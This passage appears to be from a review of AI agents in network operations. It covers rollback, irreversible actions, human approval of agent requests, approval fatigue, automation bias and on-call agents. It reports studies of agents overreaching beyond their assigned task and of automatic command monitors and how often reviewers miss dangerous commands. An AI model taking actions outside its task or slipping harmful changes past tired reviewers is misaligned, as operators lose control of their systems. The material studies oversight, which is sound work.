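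The main task was to add two sites, move two and remove one on a customer network with 25 sites. Using the same language model, the agent with the raw command line failed all six runs, and the one with the typed interface succeeded in all six. If the two interfaces were equally good, six differences in the same direction would occur by chance with a probability of

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.03.$$

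The typed interface also used about 42,000 tokens per run, compared with 375,000 for the command-line agent. This comparison somewhat favors the typed interface, because the command-line agent always ran to the 40-step limit. By then it had usually built about 85% of the required connections, and it might have finished with more steps.

This pilot was small, and Bracciale and colleagues point out that the typed interface also had its own channel for applying changes and more engineering behind it, so the result does not show how much transactions or rollback contributed. An agent limited to a typed interface also cannot make a repair that the interface's designers did not foresee, much as AWS's list of supported actions blocked the firewall repair in Takayama's test.

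No agent damaged another customer's service in any run, even with the raw command line. Bracciale and colleagues credit this partly to the agents, which gave up instead of breaking things, but mainly to the network, which kept each customer's routes in a separate table and so left the agents little chance to do harm. Ten harmless runs with the typed interface are also too few to rule out a true damage rate as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. The researchers' target for a telephone company's network is around one in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 harmless runs to demonstrate.

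Other designs use separate components to read from a system and to change it. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system in which an Observer plans the investigation but cannot run commands. A Probe runs read-only commands, and an Executor makes changes from a permitted list and logs them. A fourth component condenses the output for the Observer. When both used GPT-4o mini, AOI repaired seven of AIOpsLab's 13 problems and Stratus repaired three.

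Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to separating reading from writing. The comparison does not establish this, because Stratus also restricts its diagnosis agents to reading, and AOI differs from it in memory and in how it condenses evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired ten of the 13 with a simple reference agent, so a better model can matter more than the division of roles. The separation is still useful for safety because a misled Probe cannot change anything, but a misled Observer can request a harmful change from the Executor if that change is on the permitted list.

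### Changes that cross into someone else's network

An agent can undo only what it has permission to change. If a new connection needs edits in two companies' networks, one company's agent may finish or reverse its part without knowing what happened in the other network. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, studied when such a joint change should count as complete. A team that wrongly believes a change has worked may delete the old path it would need for rollback.

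EvidenceNet lists observations that must come from particular routers after a change. Software collects them, records where each came from, and discards them all whenever anyone makes another change through the system. Researchers replayed 45 command sequences from agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, and EvidenceNet approved the 32 that had achieved the intended result and no others. A method that saw only whether routers had accepted the commands approved none, since acceptance did not prove that routes had reached the other routers.

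In nine cases, the researchers made the evidence outdated by breaking the network after collecting good observations. A check that looked only at the content of those observations approved all nine, but EvidenceNet rejected them. Two language models reviewed 24 sets of evidence with planted defects, such as an observation that a later one contradicted, and accepted every set. Simple rules caught all 24, although the researchers had written those rules for exactly these defects.

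EvidenceNet also let agents attempt one round of repair. The agents fixed the network in all nine runs, but each time they sent commands to all three routers although only one was faulty. The prototype has no staged release or rollback, so an unsuccessful repair would have stayed in place. Each "owner" in the tests was a single router in the same laboratory, and the system assumes that routers report honestly. Separate companies might withhold such evidence or share it late.

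Two operators could combine this approach with confirmed commits. Each would apply its part of the change with a timer and confirm only after the evidence from both sides had arrived. If one side failed, both networks would revert. The timers would need to be long enough for slow evidence to arrive, and a lost message could still leave one side confirmed and the other reverted.

### Actions that rollback cannot reverse

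*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes effects that software can reverse, effects that it can only compensate for, and permanent effects. Restoring a router's filter reverses the change, but sending a second email to correct the first only compensates for it, since people have already read the first. The table lists actions for which an ordinary rollback is not enough, with suitable controls.

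| Action | What rollback leaves unsolved | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | An older copy lacks everything written since | A fresh copy first, and a waiting period before the deletion becomes final |
| Deleting backups | The means of recovery has gone | Copies in an account that the agent's credentials cannot reach |
| Sending a message | Recipients have read it and may have acted | A person's approval, or a delay in which someone can cancel it |
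| Cutting the management connection | Nobody can reach the device to reverse the change | A confirmed commit, and a separate connection for emergencies |

The usual command for a deletion does not show which category the deletion belongs to. At PocketOS, for example, the dashboard's waiting period did not apply to the API. A permission system must therefore account for how each interface behaves, not only whether a command contains the word "delete".

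Repeating an action can also do permanent harm. Suppose an agent asks a supplier's system to ship 10 replacement disks, and the system accepts the order but its confirmation gets lost. If the agent tries again, the supplier ships 20 disks. Sah and colleagues simulated lost confirmations in 12 business workflows with two small Llama models. When the software simply retried after an error, it duplicated an action's effect in 53% of trials.

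A common way to prevent duplicates is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when a program repeats a request, so that the receiver can ignore the copy. Duplicates disappeared in the three workflows whose services supported these keys, but most services did not, so the overall duplicate rate fell only to 45%. Where a service does not support the keys, an agent should check whether the first request succeeded before sending another.

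Restoring an agent to an earlier point creates the same danger, because its memory no longer includes what it has done since. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes several new systems that deal with this, for example by keeping a separate record of actions that have already affected the outside world, but all of them still depend on what the outside provider allows. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and reversal of outside effects was even rarer.

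Some designers therefore give an agent more freedom when its action is reversible. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that may take only reversible measures on its own, such as ending a login session. It must attach a reversal script to every proposal, and a person must authorise anything permanent. *Parallax* (2026) recommends saving a copy before any destructive action and requiring human approval for external effects that cannot be reversed. An agent that misunderstands the situation may get both the action and its reversal script wrong, so an operator should test both on a copy of the system before relying on the script.

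## What the engineer who reviews an agent's work can and cannot catch

Many safeguards for irreversible actions end with a person's approval. How much protection this gives depends on what the person can see and how carefully they look. Most of the measurements come from coding and office tasks, so applying them to on-call engineers is partly an inference.

### What an approval asks of the engineer

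If an online shop's checkout slows down at 3 a.m., an agent might ask the on-call engineer to approve a rollback of the payment service. The engineer has to judge whether the new version caused the slowdown, whether the command does what the agent's summary says, and whether the old version still works with the current database. The engineer has just woken up and may have little information besides that summary.

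According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of how people check an agent's work. People missed errors in long lists of the agent's steps. Summaries were shorter but could hide errors. A new interface for exploring the steps made users more confident, especially when they were wrong.

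Some requests are harmful only because of what the agent did earlier. For example, restarting a service is routine, but it may apply a bad setting that the agent wrote ten minutes before. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether reviewers notice such connections. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, in office tasks such as sending files. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

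| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the overall consequence stated and linked to log entries | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

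Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The benefit of the links is less certain. After adjustment, they reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8 points. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface.

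The volunteers came from social media communities, and nobody checked whether they were operations engineers. The consequence statements they saw were correct, but in a separate test the monitoring software meant to produce such statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer relying on it would sometimes not see the consequence that mattered.

### Approval fatigue

Reviewers also become less careful as requests pile up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding exercise with 1,053 paid testers in which one permission request was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of this drop may be because testers who click without reading get through more requests, and so make up more of the later group.

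Anthropic's automatic check, a model that reviews each command, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. People blocked only six of the commands it had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943.

This is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands in long coding sessions, but weaker evidence about on-call work. The testers were not risking a live service of their own. The danger was also visible in the command's text, whereas a rollback based on a wrong diagnosis may look safe to a person or a model. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, and did not report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

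In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. Most permission requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A plan gives people something to disagree with, though they may reject it because they dislike the approach rather than because they have found a danger.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so the true figures may be worse. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, which suggests that people still take some care with riskier requests.

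*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether setting rules in advance helps people block overreach, meaning actions outside the assigned task. The 113 participants had no software background. One group wrote rules to allow, forbid or ask about each of four kinds of action, such as deleting something. Its rate of blocking overreach was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of a group that decided on each action separately. The rule-writing group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went through.

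Fatigue alone can't explain this result, because the group with rules saw fewer requests, an average of 10.9 instead of 18. People may have assumed that their rules had already removed the dangerous requests. If an on-call team's rule requires an agent to ask before acting, the engineer on duty may have to decide at 3 a.m. The team can instead agree during the day on what the agent may never do.

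Sending a reviewer fewer requests can make approval safer if software selects the risky ones well. Suppose five of an agent's 200 requests in a shift are harmful. If the software sends only the 20 riskiest, including four of the harmful ones, and a fresh reviewer catches half of those, the reviewer stops two. If it sends all 200 and a tired reviewer catches a tenth of the harmful ones, the reviewer stops an average of one every two shifts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found the same pattern in a model of reviewers who tire, but did not test it on people.

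### Whether agents should answer the pager first

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that on-call work wastes human attention. Teams set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers unnecessarily. Agents can investigate without waking anyone, so a team could watch far more signals, such as a gradual 3% increase in delay. Tane, who is building a company on this idea, wants agents to triage every alert, fix what they can, and page an engineer only when they are stuck. The engineer would then mostly accept or reject code changes that agents propose with supporting evidence.

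*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues at Google, says that human code review cannot keep up with the volume of machine-written code. This shows why teams want help, but not that agents can take over the first response.

Tane's argument depends heavily on agents recognising when they are stuck. The agents tested on SREGym often settled on the first plausible anomaly, and an agent that believes it has found the cause has no reason to page anyone. Evidence against the argument would include cases where agents closed real outages as false alarms, or attempted many failed repairs before asking for help.

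Tane suggests a two-week trial in which an agent investigates a team's noisiest alert and posts its findings before any engineer looks. The team then counts how often an engineer concluded something the agent had not. The trial is safe and takes little effort, but it is too easy to pass. If nearly every instance of the alert is harmless, an agent that always reports a false alarm will nearly always agree with the engineers. The engineers also read the agent's conclusion first, which may influence their own.

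Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), which treats an on-call agent as an automatic control system. A controller has to be complex to handle many kinds of trouble, but that complexity makes its behaviour hard for people to predict. Agents are even harder to predict because they pursue goals in ways that a colleague would not. Hochstein's example is a set of security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

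Hochstein expects agents to repair many incidents. The danger is that their attempts to fix a complex incident they can't handle could make it worse before an engineer joins. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had changed, perhaps while the agents kept making changes.

Both predictions could come true. Suppose a company has 1,000 incidents that would each take people an hour to resolve. If agents cut 990 of them to 15 minutes but the other ten last 50 hours each, the total falls from 1,000 hours to about 750. If those ten last 100 hours each, it rises to about 1,250. A two-week trial would probably include none of the ten long incidents.

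Hochstein's forecast has no date, so a year without such an incident would not refute it. Stronger evidence against it would come from records or realistic drills showing that engineers who took over after an agent's failed repair recovered as quickly as they did from similar faults when no agent was involved. SRE-Marathon showed that agents can leave users worse off, but no engineer took over from them, so it did not test the part of the forecast about recovery by engineers.

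### Claude in Anthropic's own incidents

Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, said at QCon London in 2026 that Claude did not run the company's on-call rotation. According to the talk's description, the model "sometimes feels like an overconfident junior" (QCon London, 2026). Palcuie's examples help explain which of its errors a reviewer can catch.

On New Year's Eve, requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began to fail with internal errors. Palcuie asked Claude to investigate, and it traced the errors to a fault in the code that processes images. It then noticed about 200 accounts that were all sending exactly 22 images. They belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period, most of which had not yet sent anything. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Without that finding, Palcuie would have reported a bug to another team and would not have called in the account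 abuse team that night.

Claude did worse with a recurring cache failure. The cache stores work that Anthropic's servers have already done on prompts. When it is lost, the servers must reprocess those prompts, so the load doubles just as errors appear. Claude repeatedly mistook the extra load for the cause of the problem and recommended adding servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A written note fixed this case, but Palcuie expects the same confusion in other situations.

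Palcuie could reject the advice because he had seen earlier cache failures, but thinks a new team member would accept it. Psychologists call this tendency to rely too much on automated systems automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both from settings such as aviation, and of automation bias with AI in medical diagnosis. This evidence does not show how common such errors are in network and cloud operations.

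Anthropic's later article *Claude on call* describes how Claude took on a larger role as the first responder for failures in the systems that build and test the company's software. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and engineers review and merge most of its fixes. It also decides which alerts can wait until morning, so if it wrongly defers one, a reviewer may not see the mistake until much later. The article does not report how often Claude's diagnoses are correct. Trying this on an internal build system is also safer than trying it on a service that customers use.

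### Losing the skill to take over

Palcuie asks what an engineer learns from approving a rollback that works when an agent found the cause and proposed the fix. Senior responders know what to suspect because they have been through many failures, but junior engineers may no longer get the easy incidents they used to learn from. Palcuie also worries that engineers will have less reason to prevent the next failure if the pager no longer wakes them.

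The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who has to take over once something has gone wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual, but has had less practice. Bainbridge suspected that the first automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run plants by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

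An operator who takes over a plant also needs to know its current state. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for it. Hochstein fears that an agent will page an engineer in the middle of a failed repair, when there is no time for this.

Applying Bainbridge's argument to software is an inference. The points about the fine timing of manual control hardly apply to an engineer typing commands, but those about diagnosis and knowing the system's current state apply fairly well. They also imply that engineers may need more training as agents improve, because they will have fewer incidents to practise on.

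Recent evidence of skill loss comes from related fields. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which students with coding agents completed more of their initial tasks but understood the code less well. *Trusting the Tool* cites another, on office work, in which people who received fluent assistance felt they understood a lot but learned the least. Neither study shows how an experienced engineer's skills change over several years. D'Antonio and Xie followed on-call engineers but measured resolution times and runbook edits, not whether the engineers caught wrong advice or kept their skills.

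### Review practices that might help

Some teams, such as Amazon's Kiro team, have their agent link each claim to the query behind it. The links let a reviewer find invented or misquoted evidence quickly. They are less useful when the evidence is accurate but the inference is wrong. In Palcuie's cache failure, a link to the graph would have confirmed that the load had doubled, but adding servers would still have been the wrong response.

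A second diagnosis could expose a wrong inference if the second investigator receives the alert and the telemetry but not the first investigator's conclusion. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 39.1% of practitioners said they used another tool or agent to check an agent's work. The practice is therefore common, but the figure doesn't show whether it works. ReGeNet's reviewing agent helped only slightly, but it saw the first agent's work, so its review was not independent. Even a second investigator running on a different model could mistake the doubled load for the cause.

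Engineers could also write down their own guess before opening the agent's report. *Trusting the Tool* reports that deciding first reduced over-reliance in experiments on AI advice in other fields. This takes time, so it may suit risky changes better than routine alerts. It would also make Tane's two-week trial fairer, because the engineers' conclusions would no longer depend on the agent's.

When Claude writes postmortems for Palcuie's team, it is told to insert a to-do for a person wherever it is unsure, and the team does not treat the document as official until someone has resolved every to-do. Palcuie describes this practice without measuring its effect. The to-dos won't mark mistakes that Claude is confident about, so someone still has to read the rest, especially since later investigations may use the postmortem as evidence.

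To preserve skills, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. Bainbridge did not test either remedy. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. An on-call team could handle some low-risk incidents without the agent and practise on a live test system such as SREGym.

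Drills could also measure how often engineers accept a wrong diagnosis. They would probably understate the rate, because engineers who know they are in a drill may look harder than they would in a real incident at 3 a.m. Slipping false reports into real incidents to keep reviewers alert could make them stop trusting the agent. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures for this reason.
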